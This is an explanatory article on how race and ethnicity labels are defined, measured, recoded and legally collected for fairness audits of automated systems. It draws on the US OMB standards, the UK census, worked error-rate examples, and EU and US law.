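# Race and ethnicity categories in automated systems: how labels are defined, what errors they hide and what can replace them

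## How race and ethnicity labels enter automated systems

Banks, hospitals, police forces and employers use automated systems to score people, rank them or recognise their faces. Race and ethnicity enter many of these systems, sometimes by design and sometimes unintentionally. A demographic label is the value a dataset holds for a person's race or ethnicity, such as "Black" or "Hispanic or Latino", whoever assigned it. Labels belong to a category scheme, which is a list of permitted labels and the rules for assigning people to them. Engineers and auditors mostly borrow their schemes from government forms, so the official definitions of race and ethnicity matter well beyond the census.

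### What official statistics mean by race and ethnicity

US statisticians long treated race and ethnicity as separate categories. In *Race & Ethnicity*, a one-page public explainer, the U.S. Census Bureau treats race as whichever social group or groups people say they belong to, such as White, Black or Asian. It defines ethnicity far more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech, as only whether someone is of Hispanic origin. A Hispanic person may be of any race.

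Many people could not place themselves on a form that asked about race and Hispanic ethnicity separately. In the 2020 census, 43.5 percent of those who identified as Hispanic or Latino, over 23 million people, either reported no race or were classified as "Some Other Race" alone. This was one of the main reasons for the Office of Management and Budget's *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024), which set the categories for US federal agencies. The revisions merged the two questions into one and require agencies to report every answer as a "race and/or ethnicity" category. Agencies have until March 2029 to update existing forms, so data collected under the old and new definitions will both be in use for years.

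In Britain, the standard question asks for a person's "ethnic group" and does not mention race. People decide for themselves which group they belong to. The Government Statistical Service's *Ethnicity harmonised standard* (2011) lists ancestry, culture, identity, religion, language and physical appearance as parts of ethnicity, but states that there is no consensus on what an ethnic group is.

Racial categories also change within one country. *Understanding Race with AI*, an essay in Public Books, describes how they changed in the US census. The 1890 census had a category "quadroon" for people of one-quarter Black descent. The 1930 census hardened the "one-drop rule", under which any African ancestry made a person Black. People could not mark more than one race until 2000. In 1920, according to PRB, a population research organisation, census takers had to enter people of Indian origin as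 "Hindu" regardless of their religion. Americans of Middle Eastern or North African origin counted as White until the 2024 revision gave them their own category.

The census also changed who did the classifying. Through 1950, census takers assigned most people's race by appearance. The 1960 census began asking people to identify themselves. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) treats this as a change in what the census measured, not only in how it collected answers.

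Because of this history, researchers regard both race and ethnicity as social classifications. The Office of Management and Budget describes its categories as "sociopolitical constructs" and says they are not an attempt to define race or ethnicity biologically or genetically. There is less agreement beyond that, and the National Academies' *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) found little consensus on what race means. These social classifications still have real consequences. From 1790, US law restricted naturalisation to "free white" persons, so how someone was classified could determine whether they could become a citizen. Hanna and colleagues note that before 1952 litigants could cite Iranians both for and against a claim to whiteness.

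Engineers check a program against a set of correct answers, called ground truth. In *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018), Benthall and Haynes argue that racial statistics cannot supply a stable ground truth, because race is a fact about a person's place in a society and not a property of the person.

### Four routes into a system

Race labels enter a system most directly when a developer includes each person's race among the inputs the program uses to compute a score. Some medical formulas have worked this way. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, call such a model "subgroup-aware", and a model that never receives group membership "subgroup-agnostic".

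Automated systems can also produce race and ethnicity labels themselves. Classifiers guess race from photographs, names or addresses, and general-purpose language models can do it without special training. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) suggests this is because the books, news and research articles in their training data often mention people by name next to an ethnic, religious or national identifier. The guessed labels are often reused elsewhere. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), for example, provides race and ethnicity labels for a very large public collection of captioned web images so that others can audit the collection and the models trained on it. These labels reflect only visual appearance, so audits that use them have the same limit.

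In an audit, the auditor may keep the label separate from the system and use it only to group the results. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes two well-known cases. In one, five commercial speech-recognition systems made many more word errors for Black speakers than for white speakers. In the other, a program that selected patients for extra care gave different risk scores to Black and white patients who were about equally ill.

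Finally, race can enter a system without a label, through variables that correlate with it. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, a postal code carries much of the same information. Deleting the race column is therefore a weak safeguard, and the Stanford course text *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* calls it the easiest check to do and the hardest to defend. The problem is older than computers. The Public Books essay recounts how trade unions in the mid-twentieth-century United States replaced openly discriminatory rules with race-neutral ones and found that these did not undo discrimination and segregation at work. A rule based on wealth or social connections will keep excluding people whom earlier rules prevented from acquiring either.

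### Three labels for one person

Self-identified race is the label a person chooses. Observed race is the label another person assigns from appearance. Estimated race is a label, or a set of probabilities, that a program computes from other data such as a name, an address or a photograph. The three often agree, but they are different measurements.

Different ways of labelling a person's race or ethnicity can give different results. *Beyond the Boxes, Part 3*, a guide for health researchers by Smith, Martinez and colleagues, quotes the sociologist Wendy Roth's account of Salvador, a New York restaurant worker. Asked an open question, Salvador gives his race as Puerto Rican. The census form had no such box, so he ticked White, because in Puerto Rico his mixed ancestry had let him think of himself as closer to White than to Black. He is dark-skinned with Indigenous features, and some Americans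 see him as Black. He also believes that people take him for Hispanic because of his accent and name. A program that had only his surname would probably label him Hispanic too. A dataset could therefore list him as White, Black or Hispanic, and each label would accurately record how he answered a form, how an observer saw him or what his surname suggested. The combined race and ethnicity question adopted in 2024 could also change his self-identified label, since it lets him tick only Hispanic or Latino.

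The right label depends on what the analyst wants to know. *The multiple dimensions of race* (Roth, 2016) argues that people use the word "race" for several distinct but correlated variables, and that the choice among them can significantly change findings of inequality. Hanna and colleagues adapt Roth's scheme for people who study algorithms. A store guard who follows a customer reacts to the customer's appearance, so observed race suits a study of that kind of discrimination. The race people select on a form is more appropriate for studying disease rates or population change. Hanna and colleagues recommend collecting more than one measure where possible.

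A race label can also depend on the outcome under study. Hanna and colleagues cite survey research by Saperstein and Penner in which people who had lost a job or gone to prison were more likely to move to a darker category in later answers, while people whose position improved were more likely to move the other way. If a court system records race after an arrest, the label is not fully independent of the arrest.

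Often nobody can tell which kind of label a dataset holds. Smith and colleagues reviewed population health studies and found that the vast majority gave too little information to show how the researchers had measured race. In health records especially, a field that looks like the patient's own answer may be an admissions worker's guess.

### Error rates, calibration and disaggregated evaluation

Disaggregated evaluation means reporting a system's performance separately for each group. Barocas and colleagues explain it with the example of a system evaluated on 90 people from one group and 10 from another. If the system is right about all of the 90 and wrong about all of the 10, its overall accuracy is still 90 percent. The practice has a precedent in medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration requires clinical trial results by race, gender and age.

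Accuracy combines two kinds of error that have different consequences. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that a system wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of actual positives that it misses. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), from NIST, the US standards institute, which tests face-recognition software, explains that a miss at the door of a building means an employee has to try again, whereas a false match on live surveillance video can get an innocent person thrown out of a sports arena or detained. NIST also notes that a system normally applies one threshold to everybody because it cannot adjust to the person in the photo, but error rates can still differ between groups under that threshold.

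Suppose a clinic's program flags people for a follow-up test for a disease, and the clinic later learns which people had the disease. There are 1,000 people in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 350 | 175 |
| Ill but missed | 50 | 75 |
| Healthy but flagged | 150 | 75 |
| Healthy and not flagged | 450 | 675 |
| False positive rate | 150 of 600 = 25% | 75 of 750 = 10% |
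| False negative rate | 50 of 400 = 12.5% | 75 of 250 = 30% |

The denominators are easy to confuse. The false positive rate divides by the number of healthy people, not the number the program flagged, and the false negative rate divides by the number of ill people. Healthy people in group A are two and a half times as likely to get a needless follow-up as healthy people in group B. Ill people in group B are more than twice as likely as those in group A to miss a follow-up they need. Pooling the groups gives a false positive rate of about 17 percent and a false negative rate of about 19 percent, which don't match the rates in either group.

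But by another standard, calibration, the program treats the groups identically. A score is calibrated when it matches how often the outcome occurs, so that 70 percent of the people given a 70 percent risk turn out to be ill. Here 350 of the 500 flagged people in group A are ill, as are 175 of the 250 in group B, which is 70 percent in both. Among people not flagged, 10 percent are ill in both groups. If the program reports a 70 percent risk for flagged people and 10 percent for the rest, each score corresponds to the same rate of illness in both groups.

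The conflict arises because 40 percent of one group has the disease, compared with 25 percent of the other. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, notes that it is usually impossible to satisfy both calibration and equal false positive rates, and argues that the second is not a good measure of fairness. The same conflict arose in practice over COMPAS, a program that scores defendants in US criminal courts on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica showed that its errors differed between Black and white defendants. The company behind it reanalysed the data and defended the scores, which course notes from the University of Toronto describe as fair in the sense of being calibrated.

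So a gap in error rates does not by itself show that a system is unfair. Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible predictor will generally perform differently across groups whose circumstances differ, and that equal performance does not prove fairness either. They assume, though, that accurate prediction is what the people affected need and that the data represent them properly. If group A's recorded disease rate is higher only because doctors test that group more, the table above is misleading from its first row, and comparing the rates in it will not reveal the problem.

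### Measuring without labels, and with bad ones

Measuring fairness across groups requires knowing who is in which group. About 6 percent of LinkedIn's US members have volunteered their race or ethnicity. That is too few for general use, and people who volunteer may differ from people who do not. When the company's researchers tried to correct for this statistically, they got the direction of the bias right but could not trust its size. Osoba, He and colleagues, who built the company's current method, argue in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) that giving up on measurement would leave important biases undetectable. Their system uses surnames and locations to estimate the probability that a member belongs to each group, combines these estimates with the volunteers' answers, and then deletes the individual-level data.

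Estimated labels also contain errors, and some people are more likely to be mislabelled than others. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* summarises work by Argyle and Barber showing that the standard surname-and-address method is most likely to misclassify members of racial minorities as white when they live in wealthy, educated and politically active neighbourhoods.

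In the clinic example, the true gap in false positive rates is 15 percentage points. If the labels are wrong for one person in five, at random, in both groups, each recorded group is a mix of the two, the measured rates are about 21 and 12.5 percent, and the gap shrinks to 9 points. If instead the only errors are 200 people in group A whom the program did not flag and the dataset records as group B, the measured rates are 36 and 8 percent, and the gap grows to 28 points. The program's decisions are the same in both cases. An auditor with bad labels therefore cannot assume that the true gap is at least as large as the measured one, unless there is reason to think the labelling errors are random.

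Benthall and Haynes see a deeper version of the same dilemma. A system that ignores race will absorb the inequality already in its data, but using race means relying on categories that this inequality produced. They propose having software search for patterns of segregation in data on ancestry, appearance and the like, and using the groups it finds in place of official categories. Hanna and colleagues object that people will read the new groups as races whatever their inventors call them, and that groups that capture housing segregation may be of little use in studying courts or schools. The objection seems right at least for auditing, because if an employer discriminates against people it sees as Black, auditors need to know who those people are.

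Hanna and colleagues also want researchers to examine racial statistics as closely as they examine the algorithm, and COMPAS is their main example. The race labels in the ProPublica analysis came from a Florida sheriff's office, which sorted defendants into Black, White, Hispanic, Asian, Native American and Other. Jeff Larson, one of the journalists, told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had classified people. The race in a police record may come from the person's own answer, older state records or an officer's quick look at the person. The sociologist Pamela Oliver, who studied incarceration in Wisconsin, found that a person's recorded race can differ between records within a single jurisdiction.

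## Choosing the categories and recording what they mean

Many automated systems in the United States take their racial categories from government forms, which follow a list that federal officials drew up to help enforce civil rights law. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) first issued the list in 1977, as Statistical Policy Directive No. 15. It applies to federal surveys, grant and programme records, and the civil rights reports that companies and local governments file. Agencies may not use the categories to decide who is eligible for a federal programme.

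### The American list since 1977

The 1977 list had four races (American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White) and a separate entry for Hispanic origin. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) quotes the 1977 rule for people of mixed race, which put them in the category that "most closely reflects the individual's recognition in his community". Recognition by a community is closer to observed race than to self-identified race. The 1997 revision separated Asians from Pacific Islanders, let people report more than one race and made self-identification the preferred method.

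The 2024 revision, which merged the race and Hispanic questions, has seven categories: the five races of 1997, Hispanic or Latino, and a new one for people of Middle Eastern or North African origin. "White" now covers only people with origins in Europe. Agencies must also collect data on more detailed groups unless they obtain an exemption. Someone who ticks Asian can then tick Chinese, Asian Indian, Filipino, Vietnamese, Korean or Japanese, or write in another group. The OMB picked the largest groups in each category because small samples give imprecise figures and can make individuals identifiable.

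The Census Bureau had tested the main changes in 2015 on about 1.2 million homes. The Census Quality Reinforcement Task Force (2026), a network of census specialists that wants the government to adopt the new standard, summarises the results. "Some Other Race" fell to about 1 percent of responses when the form had a combined question and detailed boxes. It reached 15.1 percent in the 2020 census, which kept two questions. Among people of Middle Eastern or North African origin, the share who reported only White fell from 85.5 percent to 20 percent when the form had a box for them.

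Members of the public had asked the OMB to include Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese in the new category, but in the test 12.6 percent of Armenians, 8 percent of Sudanese and no Somalis chose it. Most Armenians ticked White, and most Somalis and Sudanese ticked Black. *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (Meguerditchian, 2026) gives Pew Research Center estimates of the group's size in 2024 that range from 3.1 to 5.2 million people, depending on how the analyst uses ancestry, race and other answers.

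Small changes to a form can also alter who reports more than one group. The OMB's advisers wanted to add the sentence "Note, you may report more than one group". When agencies tested it, noticeably fewer people chose more than one, and the OMB left it out. Critics of the combined question feared that it would hide Black Latinos. The evidence is mixed. The 2015 test found no significant difference in their numbers, but in later interviews with people who had described themselves as both Black and Hispanic when they signed up, about half ticked only Hispanic on the combined form.

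### A standard in force that few forms follow yet

The 2024 standard remains in force, but the government has slowed its adoption. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has moved the deadline for changing existing forms from March 2029 to September 28, 2029, without giving a reason, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). In March 2026, OMB (2026) also gave agencies another year, until March 2027, to submit their transition plans.

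In May 2026 the Census Bureau dropped its plan to put the new question in the 2027 American Community Survey, its largest survey. The survey will follow the 1997 standards, according to the notice quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026). Some other agencies have already switched to the newer standards, so an analyst has to check which definition of "White" each dataset uses.

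The 2030 census may not ask about race. In September 2026 the Census Bureau (2026) proposed to restrict demographic questions on the form, arguing that the count should be "colorblind". It would still ask about race in other surveys and could draw on government records. *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026) reports that the bureau has not said whether those records would replace people's own answers. If they did, the country's main count would rely partly on labels copied from other sources, including some that people were never asked to confirm. An outside analysis of 52,424 public comments found that 86 percent opposed the overall proposal, though commenters are not a representative sample of the public.

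### The same words in England and Wales

The census of England and Wales sorts people differently from the American lists. Its 2021 form had five broad groups (Asian, Black, Mixed or Multiple, White, and Other) divided into 19 boxes, and each person picked one.

| | US standard, 1997 | US standard, 2024 | England and Wales census, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Two questions, several races allowed | One question, several answers allowed | One question, one answer |
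| Broad groups | Five races, plus Hispanic or not | Seven | Five |
| Person with one Black and one white parent | Can tick Black and White | Can tick Black and White | Has boxes under "Mixed or Multiple" |
| Person of Lebanese origin | White | Middle Eastern or North African | Can tick "Arab", under "Other" |
| Person of Mexican origin | Hispanic, of any race | Hispanic or Latino | Has no specific box |
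| Person of Indian origin | Asian | Asian | Asian |
| Roma person | Has no specific box | Has no specific box | Has a box under "White" |

A Lebanese family could be White on one of the three forms, Middle Eastern on another and "Other" on the third. All three lists include both Indian and Chinese people under "Asian", but people use the word differently in everyday speech. In Britain it usually means someone with roots in India, Pakistan or Bangladesh, while Americans often think first of East Asia. If an American company reports that its product works well for Asian users, a British buyer may learn little about how well it works for the buyer's own Asian customers. British police forces also use their own ethnicity codes, which matter for tests of their face-search software.

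Definitions also change within one country. *Racial categories in machine learning* describes two rulings made when US law reserved naturalisation largely for white people. In 1922 the Supreme Court refused citizenship to Takao Ozawa, who was born in Japan, because he was "clearly of a race which is not Caucasian". A year later it refused Bhagat Singh Thind, an Indian from Amritsar, holding that he was not white even though it accepted that he was Caucasian.

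### What recoding does to people of mixed race

Analysts who combine datasets have to translate one scheme into another. This is called recoding, and it loses information in both directions. A record from the 1997 form that reads "White, not Hispanic" may belong to someone of Irish or Iranian descent, and the record doesn't show which. An analyst converting 2024 records to the 1997 scheme can move Middle Eastern answers back into White, but a person who ticked only "Hispanic or Latino" gave no separate race, which the 1997 scheme requires.

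People who give more than one answer change category the most. The OMB describes three ways to present them. An agency can count people in every group they ticked, so the totals exceed 100 percent. It can list the common combinations separately. Or it can put everyone with several answers into one "Multiracial and/or Multiethnic" group. The OMB wants agencies to use this last method only alongside another, because it can remove over half of the people who identify as American Indian or as Native Hawaiian from those groups. Most civil rights reporting has used a different rule, which counts anyone who ticks Hispanic as Hispanic and ignores their race. The 2024 standard ends that practice for federal tables by requiring the same rule for all seven categories, unless a programme focuses on a particular group.

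Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants who answered the combined question. Of these, 600 ticked only White, 120 only Black, 150 only Hispanic and 50 only Asian. Another 30 ticked White and Black, 30 ticked Hispanic and Black, and 20 ticked White and Asian.

| Rule | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Several groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count people in every group they ticked | 650 | 180 | 180 | 70 | – | 1,080 |
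| Put several answers in one group | 600 | 120 | 150 | 50 | 80 | 1,000 |
| Count Hispanic first | 600 | 120 | 180 | 50 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Drop anyone with several answers | 600 | 120 | 150 | 50 | – | 920 |

Now suppose the lender refused 24 of the applicants who ticked only Black, 3 of those who ticked White and Black, and 18 of those who ticked Hispanic and Black. Under the first rule the refusal rate for Black applicants is 45 of 180, or 25 percent. Under the other three it is 24 of 120, or 20 percent, although the lender's decisions are the same. Black Hispanic applicants had the highest refusal rate, but none of the four versions lists them separately. An auditor can find them only by going back to the original answers, so a dataset should keep those answers even when a published table needs fewer groups.

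Processing rules can also shift national figures. The number of Americans whom the census recorded as having two or more races rose from 9 million (2.9 percent) in 2010 to 33.8 million (10.2 percent) in 2020. The population did become more mixed, but Contreras notes that the Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of the increase to changes in how it designed the questions and coded the answers. A developer who trained one model on 2010 figures and another on 2020 figures could easily mistake the effects of those changes for a change in the population.

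### How researchers pick their groups

In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (2023), Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs analysed how fairness researchers understood race and turned it into categories in 60 papers. The papers were published between 2018 and 2020 at FAccT, a leading academic conference on fairness in computing. Few explicitly described these choices, and even fewer justified them. The papers used different ideas of race inconsistently, sometimes within a single analysis.

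The categories often resembled those in anti-discrimination law, but Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs found that the values of academic computer science mattered just as much. Those values could lead researchers to choose categories for reasons unrelated to how the people in the data are treated. For example, a researcher who wants to compare a new method with older ones has a reason to keep the groups that the older papers used. If the method handles only two groups, the researcher also has a reason to merge everyone who is not white into one group.

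The study covers one conference and ends in 2020, so it cannot show what researchers do now or what companies do. Its finding still matters to anyone who borrows a category scheme from a published paper, because the paper may never have justified the scheme. One example is the COMPAS data, from the dispute over risk scores in Florida courts. Hanna and colleagues point out that the sheriff's racial categories in these data resemble the census categories but treat Hispanic as a race and leave out Pacific Islanders. They suspect the categories go back to the 1977 federal directive. If so, researchers in the late 2010s were testing algorithms with categories that the federal government had replaced in 1997.

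### Whether counting by race entrenches it

Benthall and Haynes think that racial categories help to keep racial inequality going, so better explanations of the categories would not satisfy them. They describe a cycle in which institutions assign people to races, and housing, schools and employers then separate people along those lines, giving the groups different opportunities. The resulting differences in income, health or arrests make the categories look like natural facts about people, so institutions keep assigning them. A program trained on such data learns the pattern and allocates loans or jail terms accordingly. On this view, even a program that satisfies a formal test of fairness strengthens the categories it uses.

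Hanna and colleagues agree with much of this. They object to researchers treating race as a fixed attribute of a person, like height, because this draws attention away from the institutions that make race matter. But they expect people to read any replacement groups as races too. They cite genetics, where customers of home DNA tests read genetic ancestry as race despite researchers' warnings. Some scholars would replace race categories with descriptions such as skin tone, but they would face the same problem.

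Benthall and Haynes describe an advertising case that supports the argument for counting. Facebook once let advertisers select audiences by "ethnic affinity", with African American, Hispanic and Asian American options. It inferred this affinity from the pages and posts users engaged with, without asking their race, and insisted that affinity was different from race. The news organisation ProPublica showed that advertisers could use the options to discriminate in housing ads. Facebook withdrew the feature, but other researchers found that advertisers could still discriminate on the platform, deliberately or by accident. These researchers proposed judging an ad by the people it ends up excluding, which requires someone to know those people's race.

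Some on the political right also argue that the categories do harm, but they draw a different conclusion. Talking Points Memo reports that in May 2026 the Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by the current OMB director, Russell Vought, called the federal directive a foundation for "state-sanctioned racism." It argued that finer categories generate more grievances. Benthall and Haynes would agree that official categories are harmful but would oppose ending the count, because society would remain unequal and lose the means to show it.

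The evidence for entrenchment is historical, and the same history is a reason to doubt that changing the list of categories would achieve much. The US census counted "mulatto" people in the late nineteenth century, dropped the category in 1900, restored it in 1910 and dropped it permanently in 1930, and segregation continued through all of these changes. Auditors still have to use the categories by which people face discrimination, but they can at least record what those categories mean and who applied them.

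### Filling in a record of the choice

*Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness* (Mickel, 2024) proposes that developers of datasets and models document their categories using a framework called CIRCSheets. Mickel is concerned that developers and users can interpret the same category differently, so that a model performs badly on people whom its categories hide or leave out. The framework covers the choices and assumptions behind the categories, and the process by which people came to be placed in them. Mickel calls that process racialisation and stresses that it changes with the setting.

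The table applies the idea to an invented set of 20,000 home-loan applications. The row headings are not Mickel's, but several correspond to records the OMB requires of agencies that publish survey statistics, such as how they collected each answer and how they handled missing ones.

| Item | Entry for the invented lender |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Compare refusal rates between groups of applicants in Texas |
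| Categories | American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian, Black, Hispanic, White, Other |
| Reason for the choice | The lender adapted the 1997 federal list so that it could compare its figures with older federal ones |
| Assumptions about who belongs | White includes people of Middle Eastern origin; Asian joins all Asian populations |
| How people got their labels | 16,000 chose their own on a web form; branch staff judged 3,000 by appearance; 1,000 have none |
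| Several answers | Anyone who ticked Hispanic counts only as Hispanic; the lender put 600 others with several answers in "Other" |
| Other merging | "Other" also holds 80 Pacific Islanders and 120 people who wrote in an answer |
| Missing answers | The lender left them blank and excludes these applicants from comparisons |
| Unsuitable uses | Conclusions about Middle Eastern or mixed-race applicants; any use outside the United States |

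The developer starts by stating the purpose, because the other choices depend on it. This lender wants to find discrimination, which can follow from how staff see an applicant, from a name on a file or from a neighbourhood. The developer then lists the categories and gives a reason for using them. If the reason is that the software offered them, recording this warns readers that the categories may not suit the purpose. Third, the developer spells out who belongs in each category, so that readers can see, for example, that the refusal rate for White applicants includes Lebanese and Iranian applicants.

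The entries on labelling need the most care. The lender has mixed self-identified and observed race in one column, so an auditor should calculate refusal rates separately for the 16,000 applicants who identified their own race and the 3,000 whom staff labelled by eye before combining them. If the gap between groups appears only among the applicants labelled by staff, it may reflect how staff treat people in person or how they assign labels. The OMB has standard terms for the methods: self-report, proxy reporting by someone who knows the person, record matching from an existing file, and observer identification. Using these terms would let another analyst compare this dataset with federal data.

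The sheet also shows that the lender chose poorly when it put people who gave several answers in "Other", where they make up 600 of the 800 people. The refusal rate for "Other" therefore doesn't describe any recognisable group. The lender can fix this if it kept the original answers, but a developer can also complete every row of the sheet and leave a bad scheme in place.

### Signs of a bad choice

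A large "Other" group is the easiest sign to spot that the categories do not fit the people being recorded. In the 2020 census, more than 90 percent of the people recorded as "Some Other Race" also identified as Hispanic, according to the Census Quality Reinforcement Task Force. The form had no race option that they recognised as theirs. The COMPAS data label 343 defendants "Other", and a reader of the file cannot tell whether they were of mixed race, came from a group missing from the list or were recorded by a clerk who did not know their race. Where the form allowed write-in answers, an auditor should check whether one population accounts for most of the group.

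Merging groups can be legitimate when one is too small to report safely or precisely. The OMB tells agencies to name the groups they have combined and not to call the result "other". Readers can see from a row headed "Asian and Pacific Islander" which groups were combined, although the average may still hide large differences in error rates between the populations it covers. They learn much less from a row headed "non-white". Auditors should be suspicious when a report has fewer groups than its source data and does not explain why. They can test the effect by restoring the original groups or by trying another rule for people with several answers. If the gap between groups then disappears or changes direction, the first result depended on the recoding.

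Categories can also fail because they come from another country. If a developer used the American list in India, nearly everyone would be classed as Asian, and an audit could find no racial gap while missing discrimination by caste or religion. In England, the same list would include a Hispanic category that few people need but no way to identify Roma or Irish Travellers. A poorly matched list usually puts most people in one group and leaves several others almost empty. This can be hard to notice in an international dataset, where the totals look balanced because each country fills a different category, so developers have to check each country separately.

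## Collecting labels from people within the law

Asking people is the most direct way to learn their race, but the law may forbid the question, and few people may answer it. American mortgage lenders have to ask, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US financial regulator, gives them instructions that are a useful model for other forms.

### Asking the question

Under the CFPB's *Appendix B to Part 1003*, a lender must tell applicants that federal law requires it to ask about race and ethnicity to monitor discrimination, and that they need not answer. Applicants can tick several races, or a detailed group such as Korean without also ticking Asian. Those whose group isn't listed, such as Hmong or Dominican applicants, can write it in. Online and postal forms also have a box for "I do not wish to provide this information". This distinguishes people who refuse from people who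 overlooked the question, and any dataset should record the two separately.

Analysts who use the resulting data can undercount Hispanic or Latino applicants. Lenders report only what the applicant ticked, so a person who ticks "Mexican" alone does not appear under "Hispanic or Latino" until the analyst adds them. Analysts can also wrongly assume that the data include every race an applicant ticked. Lenders report at most five per person, counting broad and detailed groups together. If an applicant ticks White, Asian and Pacific Islander along with Korean, Vietnamese and Samoan, the lender drops one of the detailed answers and may choose which. A company that designs its own database has no reason to copy this limit.

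If a mortgage applicant declines to state their race in person or on a video call, the lender must record one based on appearance or surname, using only the broad categories, and flag that it did so. If the applicant declines on a website without video, the lender records no race. Mortgage data therefore mix self-identified and observed race, but analysts can use the flag to separate the two.

A hospital or employer could adapt the form like this: "We ask this to check whether our decisions are fair. You do not have to answer, and your answer will not affect your application. What is your race or ethnicity? Select all that apply." The second sentence has to be true, so the staff and software making the decision should not have access to the answers.

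Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, judge that self-reports probably give the most accurate labels but can also leave the most gaps, because many people won't share such details without an incentive or belief in the purpose. They recommend telling people later how the company used their answers and asking whether they still agree. People should also be able to update their answers, since how they identify can change.

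### When the people who decline are different

Suppose a lender has 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants and asks for their race only after telling them its decision. Among white applicants, 80 percent of those approved and 80 percent of those denied answer. Among Black applicants, 80 percent of those approved answer, but only 40 percent of those denied do, perhaps because they suspect their race counted against them.

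| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and answered | 680 | 640 |
| Refused and answered | 120 | 80 |
| Refusal rate among those who answered | 120 of 800 = 15% | 80 of 720 = 11.1% |
| True refusal rate | 150 of 1,000 = 15% | 200 of 1,000 = 20% |

The lender would conclude that it refuses Black applicants less often than white ones, when it actually refuses them more often. If only half of the refused Black applicants and half of the approved ones had answered, the lender would have counted 100 refusals among 500 people and found the correct refusal rate of 20 percent.

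The lender's own records contain a warning sign. The lender does not know the race of the 480 people who declined to answer, but it refused 150 of them, or 31 percent, compared with 13 percent of those who answered. Analysts often correct for this by weighting, which means counting each person who answered as more than one person, to stand in for similar people who did not. Here the lender could count each refused respondent as 1.75 people and each approved respondent as 1.25, which restores the right totals. But the refusal rates would then be 14.9 percent for Black applicants and 19.8 percent for white ones, which is still in the wrong order. The weights assume that refused applicants of both races were equally willing to answer, and they were not.

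It is more honest to report a range. Depending on who the 480 people were, the refusal rate could be from 7.6 to 26.4 percent for Black applicants and from 10.6 to 28.4 percent for white applicants. The ranges overlap so much that the lender cannot tell which group it refuses more often. Asking everyone at the start of the application would have avoided much of the problem, because the decision could not yet have affected who answered.

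### What European law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars organisations from processing personal data that reveal racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, but consent must be freely given, which is hard to show when an employer asks a job applicant. The rule also applies to estimates of a person's race. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the protection covers data that reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly. In that case, a partner's name could disclose someone's sexual orientation.

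Another exception covers processing that a law authorises for reasons of substantial public interest. The AI Act uses it to permit checks for bias. Article 10(5) of the Act originally gave this permission only to providers, the companies that develop AI systems or have them developed, and only for systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as credit scoring. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced that paragraph with a broader Article 4a. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the change took effect on July 27, 2026.

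Article 4a also covers deployers, the organisations that use a system, and AI systems that are not high-risk. A bank that buys its credit-scoring software can now rely on it directly. The permission is still exceptional, because the processing must be strictly necessary to detect or correct bias that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and it must meet six conditions.

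| Condition | Consequence for an audit |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work | The auditor has to consider these first |
| Technical limits on reuse, and strong security | The company keeps labels under a code, apart from names |
| Strict, documented control of access | The company logs who opens the data |
| No other party receives or accesses the data | The company cannot simply send the labels to an outside auditor |
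| Deletion once the company has corrected the bias or the retention period ends | Checking again later may require new labels |
| Written reasons why the processing was necessary | The company must justify each use |

Article 4a permits but does not require these checks for deployers and for systems that are not high-risk. Critics think it permits too much. The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, lists the processing of sensitive data among the areas where the Omnibus "weakens or complicates safeguards". The EU's data protection authorities supported the proposal's general aim but, Mondaq reports, named the use of sensitive data for bias detection as one of their main concerns.

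The AI Act separately bans AI systems that use biometric data, such as a person's face or voice, to sort individuals by inferred race. For example, a shop could not use cameras to guess each customer's race. The Omnibus left this ban in place. The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, so a developer can label a collection of face images to check whether any group is underrepresented, provided the GDPR also allows it. The ban also exempts categorising biometric data in law enforcement. The Act's definition of biometric categorisation leaves out sorting that is a minor part of another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. Guessing race from a surname is not covered by the ban because it involves no biometric data, but the GDPR still applies.

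### What American lenders may ask

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR, but it does restrict lenders. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), forbids them to ask about an applicant's race except in cases listed in the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*. A company offering credit cards or car loans normally cannot ask, so many lenders estimate race from names and addresses.

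The largest exception is for home loans. The CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes* requires lenders to ask for the race of people who apply for a loan to buy or refinance their main residence. Lenders to small businesses will also have to collect the owners' race, and KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* gives January 1, 2028 as the compliance date.

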